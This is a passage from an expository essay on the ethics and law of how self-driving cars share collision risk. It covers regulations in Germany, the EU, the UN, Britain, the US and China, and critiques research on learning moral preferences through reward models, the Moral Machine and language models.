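Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings and wants cars with no rules for choosing one human life over another. He argues that personal settings would mostly be selfish, would use people as mere means to someone else's survival, and would cause the most deaths. Under mandatory settings, he argues, the state would take a deeply moral decision away from individuals and would also use some people merely as a means of saving others.

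Bracanović also has a utilitarian argument against minimising deaths. It starts from the survival lottery and a similar case by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, in which doctors could save five patients by killing a healthy man who had come in for tests. Most utilitarians would forbid this, partly because people would become afraid of hospitals. Bracanović expects a mandatory setting to cause similar fear, since a car might kill someone who merely happened to be crossing the street. The fear might be greater because nearly everyone uses roads, whereas doctors would seldom find a healthy visitor whose organs matched five patients.

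This argument is weak. People use roads every day, but what matters is how often a car must choose whom to harm, which may be hardly ever. Traffic already kills people at random, yet people still travel, and a mandatory setting would reduce each person's average risk. Bracanović anticipates this reply and answers that the hospital scheme would also improve people's chances of survival but would still terrify them. In that scheme, however, doctors would kill someone who was in no danger. The closest equivalent on the road is a car swerving into a person on the pavement, and a mandatory setting could rule that out while still minimising harm on the road.

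Bracanović concedes that a mandatory setting would save the most lives, but prefers no setting because that would save more lives than selfish settings would, without the moral damage. Bracanović supposes, for illustration, that cars without a setting would eliminate 80% of road deaths and that a setting could eliminate the other 20%. If so, rejecting a setting on principle would result in a great many deaths. The real difference is probably far smaller, since braking is the best response in most emergencies.

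In a practical version of this proposal, Hölzer (2025) argues in *Enter Technico* that cars should brake by default in a crash rather than swerve. A car that followed this rule would not compare people's lives in the last second before a collision.

But every planner has to divide risk in normal driving. In the example with the truck and the cyclist, software that treated every collision as equally bad, whoever it would hurt, would keep the car exactly midway between them. Compared with a planner that counted everyone's harm equally, this would halve the occupant's risk and double the cyclist's. The car would take the same position if its software counted harm to the occupant four times as much as harm to the cyclist. A car can therefore strongly favour its occupants without any rule about whose life matters more, because its software doesn't account for how easily a cyclist gets hurt.

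### Leaving it to the company

The best reason to let manufacturers decide is that they know what their software can do, while a legislature could easily require something that no car can measure. A company that makes the decision can also correct it quickly, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible. Lin thinks industry should at least try to develop standards before regulators step in. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, however, argue in a 2025 book that the public has to decide whom cars should save, and that regulation has to combine public morality with moral theory. In a review of the book, Hölzer largely agrees, but objects that it has no engineer in it and relies too much on the industry's promises.

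Millar replies that engineers' ability to build the software doesn't give them the authority to make moral decisions for everyone who uses it. Competition is a more practical worry. Contissa and colleagues expect it to push manufacturers towards protecting passengers, because passengers choose which car to buy or hire.

Bracanović quotes an example from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which two companies each sell cars that eliminate 80% of road deaths. If human drivers would have killed 1,000 people, the first company's cars would kill 100 passengers and 100 pedestrians, and the second's would kill 20 passengers and 180 pedestrians. Buyers would flock to the second company, although the total number of deaths is the same.

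Buyers can reward the second company only if they know how its cars divide the risk. Secrecy would weaken this pressure, but it would also keep pedestrians from learning how the cars treat them. Liability counters the pressure, because a company that endangers pedestrians may have to compensate them. One of Lin's suggestions is to limit manufacturers' liability by law, as some countries do for vaccine makers, so that fear of lawsuits doesn't keep a life-saving product off the market. This might bring safer cars to the road sooner, but it would remove one of the few financial reasons a company has to protect people who aren't its customers. A legislature that granted such protection would need to set its own limit on the risk to third parties.

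Companies could also set the trade-off themselves while trying to follow their users' values. Thoma describes designers who set a car according to their best estimate of what its users would want on reflection. Because the users would have no control over the setting, most of the responsibility would stay with the designers. This might avoid the burden on customers that Lin describes, but it would be no fairer to pedestrians if the designers consulted only the people who ride in the cars.

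### When nobody in the car owns it

Most of these arguments concern a private owner, but most cars that now drive with nobody at the wheel belong to fleets. This weakens Millar's case considerably. A robotaxi's owner is a company, which has no end-of-life decision to make. The passenger's life is at stake, but the passenger has hired the car for perhaps fifteen minutes and may be sharing it with people who disagree about the setting. An app could ask before each ride how much weight to give the passenger's safety, but it is hard to see why paying for a short trip should entitle someone to decide how much danger a cyclist will face along the way.

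The legal advantage of the knob also disappears if the company chooses the setting, because the company, like the programmer, does not risk death in a crash. It does owe its passengers care in return for the fare. In an American case from 1842, *United States v. Holmes*, sailors had thrown 14 passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat, and the judge told the jury that sailors owed passengers more than they owed themselves. The case shows why a transport company may not protect itself at its passengers' expense, but it does not settle what the company may do to a pedestrian, because everyone in the lifeboat was either crew or a passenger.

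A fleet also changes the prisoner's dilemma, because its customers sometimes walk past its cars. In the example with five pedestrians, suppose a company runs a share s of the cars in a city and its customers always ride with it. Making its cars selfish spares each customer one unit of risk as a passenger but adds 5s units as a pedestrian. Once the company has more than a fifth of the cars, an impartial setting makes its own customers safer overall. A private owner with one car among thousands never reaches that share. But customers pay the company only for safe rides, so even a large fleet may have little commercial reason to choose the setting that is best for them.

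Who decides can also affect how a car treats uncertainty. Thoma distinguishes a car that acts for its individual user from one that acts for a designer or regulator responsible for many cars. Suppose one path will certainly do a passenger a harm of 0.1, while another has a 5% chance of doing a harm of 1. A cautious passenger might reasonably prefer the certain, smaller harm. Over 10,000 such cases, however, the first path would cause 1,000 units of harm and the second only about 500. Thoma argues that anyone deciding for all the cars should choose the path with the lower average harm, because this will almost certainly cause less harm in total. A fleet's software might therefore take a risk that many of its passengers would refuse, even if it gave their safety exactly the weight they wanted.

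The state has a stronger case for setting limits on fleets than on private cars, because it would be overriding a company's policy rather than an owner's conscience, and because the people who bear the extra risk have no contract with the company. Within those limits, the company could still choose how cautiously its cars drive, and could put everyone's safety ahead of its passengers' comfort and time.

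A majority vote would not prove that the limits were right, as Bracanović points out about referendums on any moral question. But pedestrians can at least vote out a legislature that endangers them, which they can't do with a taxi company. Hölzer warns that a system built to minimise crashes could shift danger from occupants to vulnerable road users. The limits would therefore have to cover more than the number of crashes, or the company would still decide who benefits.

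## What do laws and official guidelines require?

A few governments already limit how a driverless car may distribute risk among people. Under German law and the EU's approval rules, its software may not give people outside the car lower priority than people inside. That rules out the settings that favor passengers on the "ethical knob" that Contissa and colleagues proposed. But neither Germany nor the EU has told manufacturers whether a car should hit one person to avoid hitting five.

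### The German commission

In July 2016, the German transport ministry set up an Ethics Commission whose members included lawyers and philosophers, under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published a set of ethical rules, and Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, traced what became of them in law. Hardly anyone disputes the rule that human life comes before animals and property. Rule 9, on unavoidable accidents, is harder to apply:

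- It bans "any distinction based on personal features", such as age or gender.
- It also bans offsetting victims against one another.
- General programming "to reduce the number of personal injuries" may nevertheless be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

The ban on offsetting seems to clash with the permission to reduce injuries, and according to Kirchmair, the commission's members could not agree on an explanation. They cited a Constitutional Court judgment on hijacked aircraft, which holds that sacrificing innocent people to save others degrades them to mere instruments. But they also reasoned that nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the software, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including those who later die when it is applied. The commission refused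 to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but accepted that it might be allowed to reduce the number of victims when several people are already in immediate danger.

The commission's position resembles Hübner and White's rule protecting bystanders. It gives no clear answer when a car must hit either a wall or some pedestrians. Protecting people who are not involved favours hitting the wall, but the commission also held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, which favours sparing the passenger.

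The commission doubted that anyone could write a rule for a true dilemma. It explained that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame, and that programmers can't turn such a verdict into an instruction. German lawyers had been discussing these verdicts since at least 1915, when Josef Kohler asked whether a court should punish a driver who cannot stop and can only choose whom to hit, and answered "certainly not". Kirchmair points out that a court judges one person afterwards, while a legislature has to decide beforehand for every car.

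### What the German Act leaves open

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act took effect in July 2021. Under section 1e, a car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- (a) Its design serves to avoid and reduce harm.
- (b) If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it takes account of their importance, "with the protection of human life having the highest priority".
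- (c) If harm to human life is unavoidable whatever the car does, it makes no "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

The legislature thus adopted the ban on considering personal features but not the general ban on offsetting victims, and it did not require cars to save the larger group. Suppose a car is heading for five people and could turn towards one instead. A program that minimises deaths would kill one person, a program that never swerves would kill five, and a program that chooses at random would kill three on average. Kirchmair reads the Act as allowing all three.

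A decree of June 2022 added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", after the Mercedes executive who had spoken of saving "the one in the car". If the car can save its occupants only by endangering other road users or uninvolved people, those people's protection "must not be subordinated to the protection of the occupants". The rule is weaker than the commission's ban on sacrificing non-involved people. A car programmed to count every life equally could still mount the pavement and kill one pedestrian to save its four occupants, which the commission's ban would forbid. The decree arguably allows this because the car gives the pedestrian's life the same weight as each occupant's.

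Kirchmair thinks the state should not leave this choice to companies. The argument rests on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect life:

1. If the state orders cars to save the larger group, it is responsible for the deaths in the smaller one.
2. If it forbids them to, it lets more people die than necessary.
3. If it makes no rule, private companies decide who dies.

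Kirchmair concludes that the state's duty to protect life might favour saving the larger group, since the state has to justify itself in every case. This conclusion has further support because cars mostly compare chances of harm rather than certain deaths, and the European Court of Human Rights has accepted lethal risks before. When Russian forces used gas to end the siege of a Moscow theatre, the court found that this did not in itself violate the hostages' right to life, partly because they had a real chance of surviving. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save those hostages, whereas hitting a pedestrian does not help that pedestrian.

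The argument is more convincing as a criticism of leaving the matter to companies than as a case for any particular answer. The Convention's listed exceptions to the right to life, such as defence against unlawful violence, do not fit traffic, and only the court could settle what Article 2 requires. Kirchmair also treats road users as a community facing similar risks, which is doubtful for lifelong cyclists.

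### The European experts' alternative

In the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an independent expert group recommended that self-driving cars put no category of road user at greater risk than the same amount of conventional driving would. The group also thought that cars might have to behave differently around vulnerable road users, who are less protected, for instance by slowing down or leaving more room.

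The experts declined to prescribe an answer to every dilemma and wanted the public to help find answers. One reason, Kirchmair reports, was that there may be no clear point at which a car should switch from managing risk to resolving a dilemma. They considered a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash acceptable if it followed from how the car had been sharing risk all along to make roads safer and road users more equal. The developers of the Munich planner set out to meet these recommendations.

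This approach covers the everyday decisions that the German rules mostly miss. But a comparison with conventional driving sets only a minimum standard and, like Waymo's crash figures, does not show whether different software would share the risk more fairly.

### What the EU will approve

The binding European text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It governs type approval for fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, on a predefined route or in car parks. Type approval is the official check that a vehicle model must pass before sale. The regulation does not cover Tesla's supervised system, because a driver remains responsible.

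For emergencies, the regulation repeats Germany's ban on giving people different weight based on personal characteristics. The protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside". The car's strategy for avoiding a collision or making it less severe should also consider how vulnerable the road users involved are.

If subordinating someone means giving their life less weight, the EU has banned any passenger weight above 0.5 but has not expressly banned a lower one. Millar's self-sacrificing old driver could therefore perhaps choose a lower weight for herself, though an owner could not choose extra protection. The manufacturer would still have to show that the altruistic setting posed no unreasonable risk to the car's occupants.

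However, the ban on favouring occupants appears under "critical traffic scenarios", and most risk sharing happens in normal driving. In normal driving, the car must keep "appropriate distances" from others and give the highest priority to protecting human life. A manufacturer could argue that its car may slightly favour passengers when choosing its position between a truck and a cyclist, provided that it does not do so in an emergency. A regulator could reply that the priority on human life also covers the cyclist, but the text does not settle the question.

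The definition of "unreasonable risk" has a similar gap because it compares the overall risk to occupants and other road users with that of a manually driven vehicle. Suppose human drivers would injure 60 occupants and 40 cyclists over some distance, while a driverless fleet would injure 10 occupants and 45 cyclists. The total falls from 100 to 55, so the fleet could pass, but it would fail the expert group's test because it injures more cyclists.

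Investigators may also struggle to prove that a car broke the rule. In what ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls the Molly problem, an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it. ITU (2021) asked the public what the car should have recorded. The EU requires a record of when emergency operation began and ended and of any detected collision, with the reason, time and position. Its list does not include the paths the planner rejected or the people it expected to hit on each, which are the records that would reveal a preference for the passenger.

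So far, the rules apply to few vehicles. Under the scheme for driverless vehicles, manufacturers may register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission prepared to lift that limit for automated valet parking in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). A car parking itself may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anyone in its path. The amendment did not change the emergency rules for other driverless cars.

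National law and EU product liability law, not type approval, determine who pays after a crash. EU product liability law will expressly treat software as a product under a directive that applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. In Germany, the car's registered keeper is liable to victims even when not at fault, so a robotaxi company would normally pay through its insurer. The manufacturer may also be liable if the car was defective.

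### The UN texts

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties.

One is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Each member decides whether to bring it into its own law. The other is a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it cannot be in force before the end of January 2027.

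*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes the main driving requirements from the draft technical regulation. The car's driving must not cause a collision, and when one is unavoidable, the system must "aim to mitigate its severity". None of the quoted requirements ranks occupants against third parties. "Severity" could mean the total harm, the worst single injury or the force of the impact, and a car might take a different path under each meaning.

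An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, is more cautious. In the copy on Lexploria, a legal database, the system must avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one". This sentence therefore doesn't require the car to swerve if that would cause another collision.

The new texts rely mainly on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the forum's explanation that it gave the safety case more weight than tests with fixed pass marks. A manufacturer that offered a personal ethics setting would presumably need to make its safety case for every option it offers. Each country still decides its own liability rules.

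### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer than they would be without such cars. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had compared this standard with two others: being safer than the average driver, and being as safe as a driver who is never at fault for an accident. They discussed "equity in the distribution of risk" separately.

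Both aims in the Act concern how safe the cars are, not who benefits, so a fleet might achieve them while favouring its passengers unless the principles also address how it shares risk. A regulator could argue that a careful and competent driver does not squeeze past a cyclist to get further from a truck, but that reading of "careful" would go well beyond measuring crashes.

The Act does not expressly forbid a personal ethics setting, but an owner would struggle to add one alone, because a company has to put the car forward for authorisation and then answer for how it drives. This company, which the UK government calls the authorised self-driving entity, may be the manufacturer, a software designer or a joint venture. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Under an earlier Act of 2018, the insurer compensates victims first and can then claim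 against whoever was at fault.

The United States had no federal regulation of automated driving systems as of March 2026, according to Sidley. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet general safety standards. NHTSA asked for views on the UN draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), but Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy it into law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and aims to replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework.

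Kirchmair found no US federal or state rule on moral dilemmas in 2023. Arizona requires a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its system fails, which reduces the chance of a crash but does not determine whom the car should hit. California requires permits and proof that a company can pay $5 million in damages. Since July 2026, police there have also been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Such rules make a company answerable if its car speeds past a school, but not for how much weight it gives passengers when the car must choose whom to hit.

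An American owner who wanted a selfish setting would therefore face no specific ban, at least according to Kirchmair's survey. The main deterrent is the risk of a lawsuit after a crash, in which a state court would decide whether the company or the owner had been negligent, or whether the software was defective. Juries might effectively limit such settings, but only case by case and after somebody had been hurt.

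China took part in drafting the UN texts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that China's national regulation builds on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. The UN draft would not stop a manufacturer from favouring occupants or offering owners a setting that controls this, so whether China forbids either depends on what it has added. Under liability rules the city of Shenzhen adopted in 2022, the owner or manager of a car without a driver pays first and can then seek compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

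### Banned, required and left to the manufacturer

| | Banned | Required | Left to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Weighting by personal characteristics; ranking people outside below occupants | Avoiding and reducing harm; human life before animals and property | Whether to hit one person to save several |
| EU | The same two things, in emergencies | Attention to vulnerability; overall risk no higher than with manual driving | Whether numbers count; the exact room each road user gets |
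| UN texts (not yet binding) | Causing a collision | Reducing the severity of unavoidable collisions; a safety case | Whose injuries matter most |
| Britain | Nothing specific to collision choices in the Act | Safety at least equal to careful and competent drivers | How to share the benefit, within the Safety Principles |
| United States | Nothing specific to collision choices, as of 2023 | General vehicle standards and state traffic law | Nearly the whole trade-off, subject to lawsuits |

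So a company could give its passengers triple weight in Phoenix without breaking any rule on collision choices, but the same software would violate the Mercedes rule in an emergency in Munich. Even a manufacturer that uses equal weights has considerable freedom, because it also estimates the harm.

Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier example with the truck and the cyclist estimated the cyclist's harm at twice the occupant's instead of four times. A car that weighed both people equally would then drive 12.5 cm closer to the cyclist. This would raise the cyclist's actual risk by 41% and cut the occupant's by 29%, but a regulator who checked only the weights would miss the change because the weights would still be equal.

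## How can a driving policy learn moral preferences?

A regulator can inspect the weights and harm estimates in a hand-written planner, but has to ask how developers trained a learned policy. Developers can train the policy to copy human drivers, to maximise a reward formula they write themselves, or to maximise one fitted to people's judgements about which of two manoeuvres is better. The policy then reflects the values of the recorded drivers, the engineers or the people who made the judgements, though perhaps badly.

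### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human driving, so it needs no moral theory. If the recorded drivers leave cyclists 1.5 metres, the policy learns to leave about 1.5 metres, and nobody has to decide how much a cyclist's safety counts. The policy also learns the drivers' faults, such as the racial bias drivers showed at Portland's crossings.

A policy that imitates good drivers can also learn the wrong lesson from them. *SAFER* (2026) describes causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the driver's action instead of what caused it. Suppose that drivers in the recordings usually slow down for a cyclist just after the car in front has done so. The policy may learn to respond to the brake lights, and then pass a cyclist at full speed when there is no car in front. Small errors also build up. Once the car has drifted away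 from the recorded paths, it is in situations that the drivers never faced, and recordings without mistakes don't show how to correct one.

*DriveDPO* (2025) warns that imitating human drivers often produces paths that look human but may be unsafe. In the *CurricuVLM* (2025) simulations, a policy that copied expert drivers completed 58.6% of its route in ordinary traffic and 53.2% in dangerous scenarios.

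### Writing the reward by hand

In reinforcement learning, a policy can learn from the results of driving badly, but somebody has to write the reward. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) uses a very simple one. A path without a collision receives its rate of progress, and a path with a collision receives −1, whether the car hits a truck or a child. This formula also trades collision risk against progress. If full progress counts as 1, a path with full progress and a 5% chance of a collision receives 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average, which is more than the 0.85 for a collision-free path with 85% of the progress.

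Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, build much more ethics into training. Their reward covers speed, progress, smoothness and arrival, with a penalty of 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a vulnerable road user. They add a separate cost for risk, based on the probability and severity of collisions. They take this cost from the Munich planner but leave out its responsibility term.

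The policy has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping this cost below a limit. Training does this by maximising

J − λ(D − η)

where J is the expected reward, D is the expected total risk cost and η is the limit. The number λ acts as a price on risk. It rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is within it. The engineers therefore choose how much risk is acceptable, and training finds the price that keeps the policy there.

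Dangerous moments are rare even in city traffic, so the risk cost was nearly always close to zero and the policy had little to learn from. Li and Okhrin therefore trained it more often on the stored experiences whose reward or cost it had predicted worst. This increases how often the policy is trained on rare dangerous events, but does not make a given injury count for more.

They trained the policy in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenarios that Waymo recorded in American cities, and tested it on 75 others. The "ethical" version counted everyone's risk, the "selfish" version counted only the car's own, and the "standard" version had no risk cost. The table gives the average risk scores in the test.

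| Version | Limit on risk cost | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The ethical version put others at the least risk under every limit. Without the extra practice on dangerous events, the risk to others under the strictest limit was 0.165 instead of 0.071. In one test scenario, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The ethical version stayed behind the cyclist, while the standard version overtook with very little room.

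Li and Okhrin were surprised that the ethical version was also safer for the car under two of the three limits, and they conclude that considerate driving protects the car too. They may be right, but the comparison is not quite fair because the two versions use different cost formulas, so a limit of 0.6 is not equally strict for both. The "selfish" version was also not entirely selfish, since it still lost 15 points for hitting a pedestrian. As with the Munich planner, the test scores come from the same risk estimates that the training was meant to reduce.

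The study shows that a policy can learn to respect a trade-off that somebody has written down. But the only moral preferences used in training were those of the engineers, who chose the weights, the penalties and the limit.

Dargasz (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Attaching numbers to outcomes fits naturally with consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. A reward based on those numbers has no obvious place for Keeling's distinction between doing harm and allowing it. An engineer could add a penalty for turning towards a bystander, but would have to anticipate the need for it.

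Dargasz proposes an agent that learns reasons from corrections. In the main example, a delivery robot crosses a bridge and ignores somebody who has fallen into the river. A judge tells the robot that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds this to its list of rules. Later corrections can teach it which rule takes precedence when two conflict. People could read such a list, unlike a neural network's parameters. But Dargasz has tried the design only in small simulated worlds, and acknowledges the objection that it neglects consequences and their probabilities. This is a serious gap for a car, which mostly deals with small chances of harm.

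### From comparisons to a reward

Most people could watch a car pass a cyclist twice and say which pass was better, though few could say how many points the car should lose for passing too closely. Developers can use such comparisons to train a reward model, a learned function that scores actions by how well they match human preferences. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared two-second driving clips side by side.

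The usual link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two clips, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If two clips have equal scores, people should choose each one half the time. If a wide pass scores 2 and a close pass scores 1, people should prefer the wide pass 73% of the time, rising to 95% if the difference is 3.

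To fit the reward model, developers use the formula to infer scores from people's choices. They start with a neural network that gives more or less arbitrary scores. For each comparison, they calculate how probable those scores make the person's actual answer, then adjust the network to make such answers more probable. If 75 out of 100 people prefer the wide pass, the best fit scores it higher than the alternative by ln 3, or about 1.1. Because the network computes its scores from features such as speed and distance, it can also score manoeuvres that nobody has compared.

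The reward model then replaces or supplements the hand-written reward during training. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes this as a loop in which people compare samples of the policy's recent behaviour, developers refit the reward model, and the policy trains on the new scores.

A difference in scores reflects how reliably people agree, not how much is at stake. If 95% of people would rather a car hit a bin than a parked van, the formula gives a difference of 2.9. In the 2015 surveys, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice a passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, a difference of only 1.2. A policy that multiplied these differences by probabilities would give more weight to sparing the van than to sparing the ten pedestrians. Developers could reduce this problem by asking people to compare risks, such as a 1% chance of one outcome and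 a 3% chance of another, but the usual comparisons of clips do not include such choices.

Another difficulty, according to research cited in *RoDiF* (2026), is that the formula does not match real preferences when it adds up the rewards within each clip. For example, if a car earns its reward only on arrival, two clips that end before then get equal scores, even if one shows the car going the wrong way. Some "preferences" in driving research also come from software rather than people. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a program scores the candidate paths and sorts them into groups using two thresholds.

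### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied this method to collision choices. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking alone cannot prevent a collision, and the policy must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers describing details such as the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. The policy makes one decision per scenario, so no car drives, even in simulation.

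The experiment went as follows:

1. A rulebook determined the right answer in each scenario under two moral theories. The "utilitarian" answer was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians, and the "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course.
2. Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied these theories, compared pairs of actions and chose the more ethically appropriate one.
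3. The researchers fitted a reward model to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. The policy trained on 160 of the scenarios for two million steps. The reward model had a weight of 0.7 in its reward, and a hand-written safety reward had a weight of 0.3.
5. The researchers tested the policy on the other 40 scenarios.

The policy chose the casualty-minimising action in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). A policy trained directly on a hand-written reward, without human feedback, reached a peak accuracy of 90.3%. These figures are not quite comparable, because the second is the highest point on a training curve and doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 40. But the gap is too large to be explained by this difference in measurement.

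Mbrice and colleagues write that the policy "learned human ethics as humans practice it, not as philosophers define it". They argue that the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to steering harm towards somebody else, and that the policy learned this preference.

The policy's choices do not support this. It never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although that was the right answer in 100 of them. If the test scenarios had the same mix, the policy got all 20 of the left-hand cases wrong and 17 of the other 20 right. The policy seems much more likely to have lost one of its three options than to have an unusual moral outlook. A person who dislikes steering towards people should be reluctant to swerve in either direction, yet the policy did swerve right. Left-hand swerves might have differed in some way the raters disliked, but the researchers would have to show that the raters rejected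 them.

The explanation based on self-sacrifice is also hard to reconcile with the scoring. If the correct action is the one that hits the fewest pedestrians, a policy that sacrificed its passengers to spare pedestrians should usually have scored well.

The paper itself offers another explanation. During training, the reward model's scores levelled off while the policy's results by the casualty-minimising standard kept getting worse. In a chart caption, the researchers attribute this divergence to overfitting, which means that the reward model had fitted accidental quirks in the raters' answers instead of a general pattern. They had already updated the reward model less often to reduce this problem. Yet they maintain in their discussion that the self-sacrificing behaviour "is not an artifact of model failure". If the reward model was overfitted, the policy's behaviour is poor evidence of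 what even these two raters valued.

In their control experiments, the policy reliably learned the "Kantian" rule, but the researchers acknowledge that this rule gives the same answer every time. The run without human feedback suggests that the problem arose in the part of the system that used feedback. That part includes both the raters' values and the model fitted to them, and the experiments do not show which was at fault.

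A better test would compare the policy's decisions with the raters' own choices in new scenarios. Disagreement with the casualty-minimising rule proves little, because a policy choosing at random would disagree with it about two-thirds of the time. Researchers could also swap left and right in every scenario and check whether the policy's choices swapped too. Mbrice and colleagues accept that two raters cannot represent people in general. Their experiment is more useful as a warning that a policy can appear to have learned moral preferences when its training has failed.

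### Letting 1.3 million people vote

An earlier project used data from far more people. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 players of the Moral Machine. It described each outcome by 23 features, including the number of victims, whether they were passengers, and how many were children or doctors.

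For each player, the researchers estimated a list of weights, one per feature, that best explained the player's choices. They used a formula similar to Bradley-Terry but based on the normal curve, then averaged the players' lists into one. In a dilemma, the car would multiply each outcome's features by the average weights, add up the results and choose the outcome with the highest total. It would do this only if every technical way to avoid the dilemma had failed and the law did not determine the choice. Averaging beforehand makes the method fast enough for an emergency, when a car would not have time to run a million separate models.

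The system chose the same outcome as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options, and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how much the averaging distorts the vote, not whether the decisions are morally right or each player's model is accurate. Players made only about 14 comparisons each. In a test with artificial voters and ten features, 30 comparisons per voter gave an accuracy of 84.3%, and 100 gave 92.4%, so many of the players' models were probably rough. Noothigattu and colleagues also acknowledge that the features include gender and profession but not probabilities or degrees of harm. German and EU rules would now forbid a car to use gender or profession, and a car could hardly make these decisions without considering how likely and how severe the harm would be.

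Averaging can also be unfair to minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a population of two groups, each with its own list of weights. Even if everyone answers honestly, the smaller group wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and it wins even less as the groups' disagreement grows. For example, if a tenth of voters are cyclists and they agree with everyone else about half of all cases, the paper's formula implies that they win about 7% of the disputed cases. If the two groups agree about only a sixth of all cases, the cyclists win about 2% of the disputed ones. If people exaggerate their views to influence the average, the majority wins every disputed case whenever the outcome is stable.

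A single reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons can be even harsher on minorities. If nine people in ten prefer one of two manoeuvres, that manoeuvre gets the higher score, and a policy that always takes the higher score never does what the minority wants. One alternative that Feffer and colleagues discuss is to pick one voter at random and follow that person's preferences. This gives each group influence in proportion to its size and gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, but the public might find it hard to accept that a randomly chosen stranger's views had decided who was hit.

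### Asking a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on a great deal of writing about right and wrong, so a developer might have one judge manoeuvres instead of recruiting raters. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested four models on Moral Machine dilemmas. Their preferences mostly ran in the same direction as people's, for instance towards saving more lives, but were more uncompromising. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) tested 52 models and found that proprietary models, and open ones with more than 10 billion parameters, came fairly close to human judgements.

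*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) is the largest of these tests. It covered 75 model versions, most of which answered 10,000 dilemmas. For each model version, Takemoto measured how strongly it favoured nine features, such as youth or being a pedestrian, and calculated how far these preferences were from the human average. A model ten times larger was about 21% closer to the human average. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially small ones. Nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

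But being closer to the average player is not always an improvement, since many players rejected their own bias towards high-status characters when they could choose directly how much status mattered. By this measure, a model that ignored status and gender, as German law requires of a car, would count as further from human judgement.

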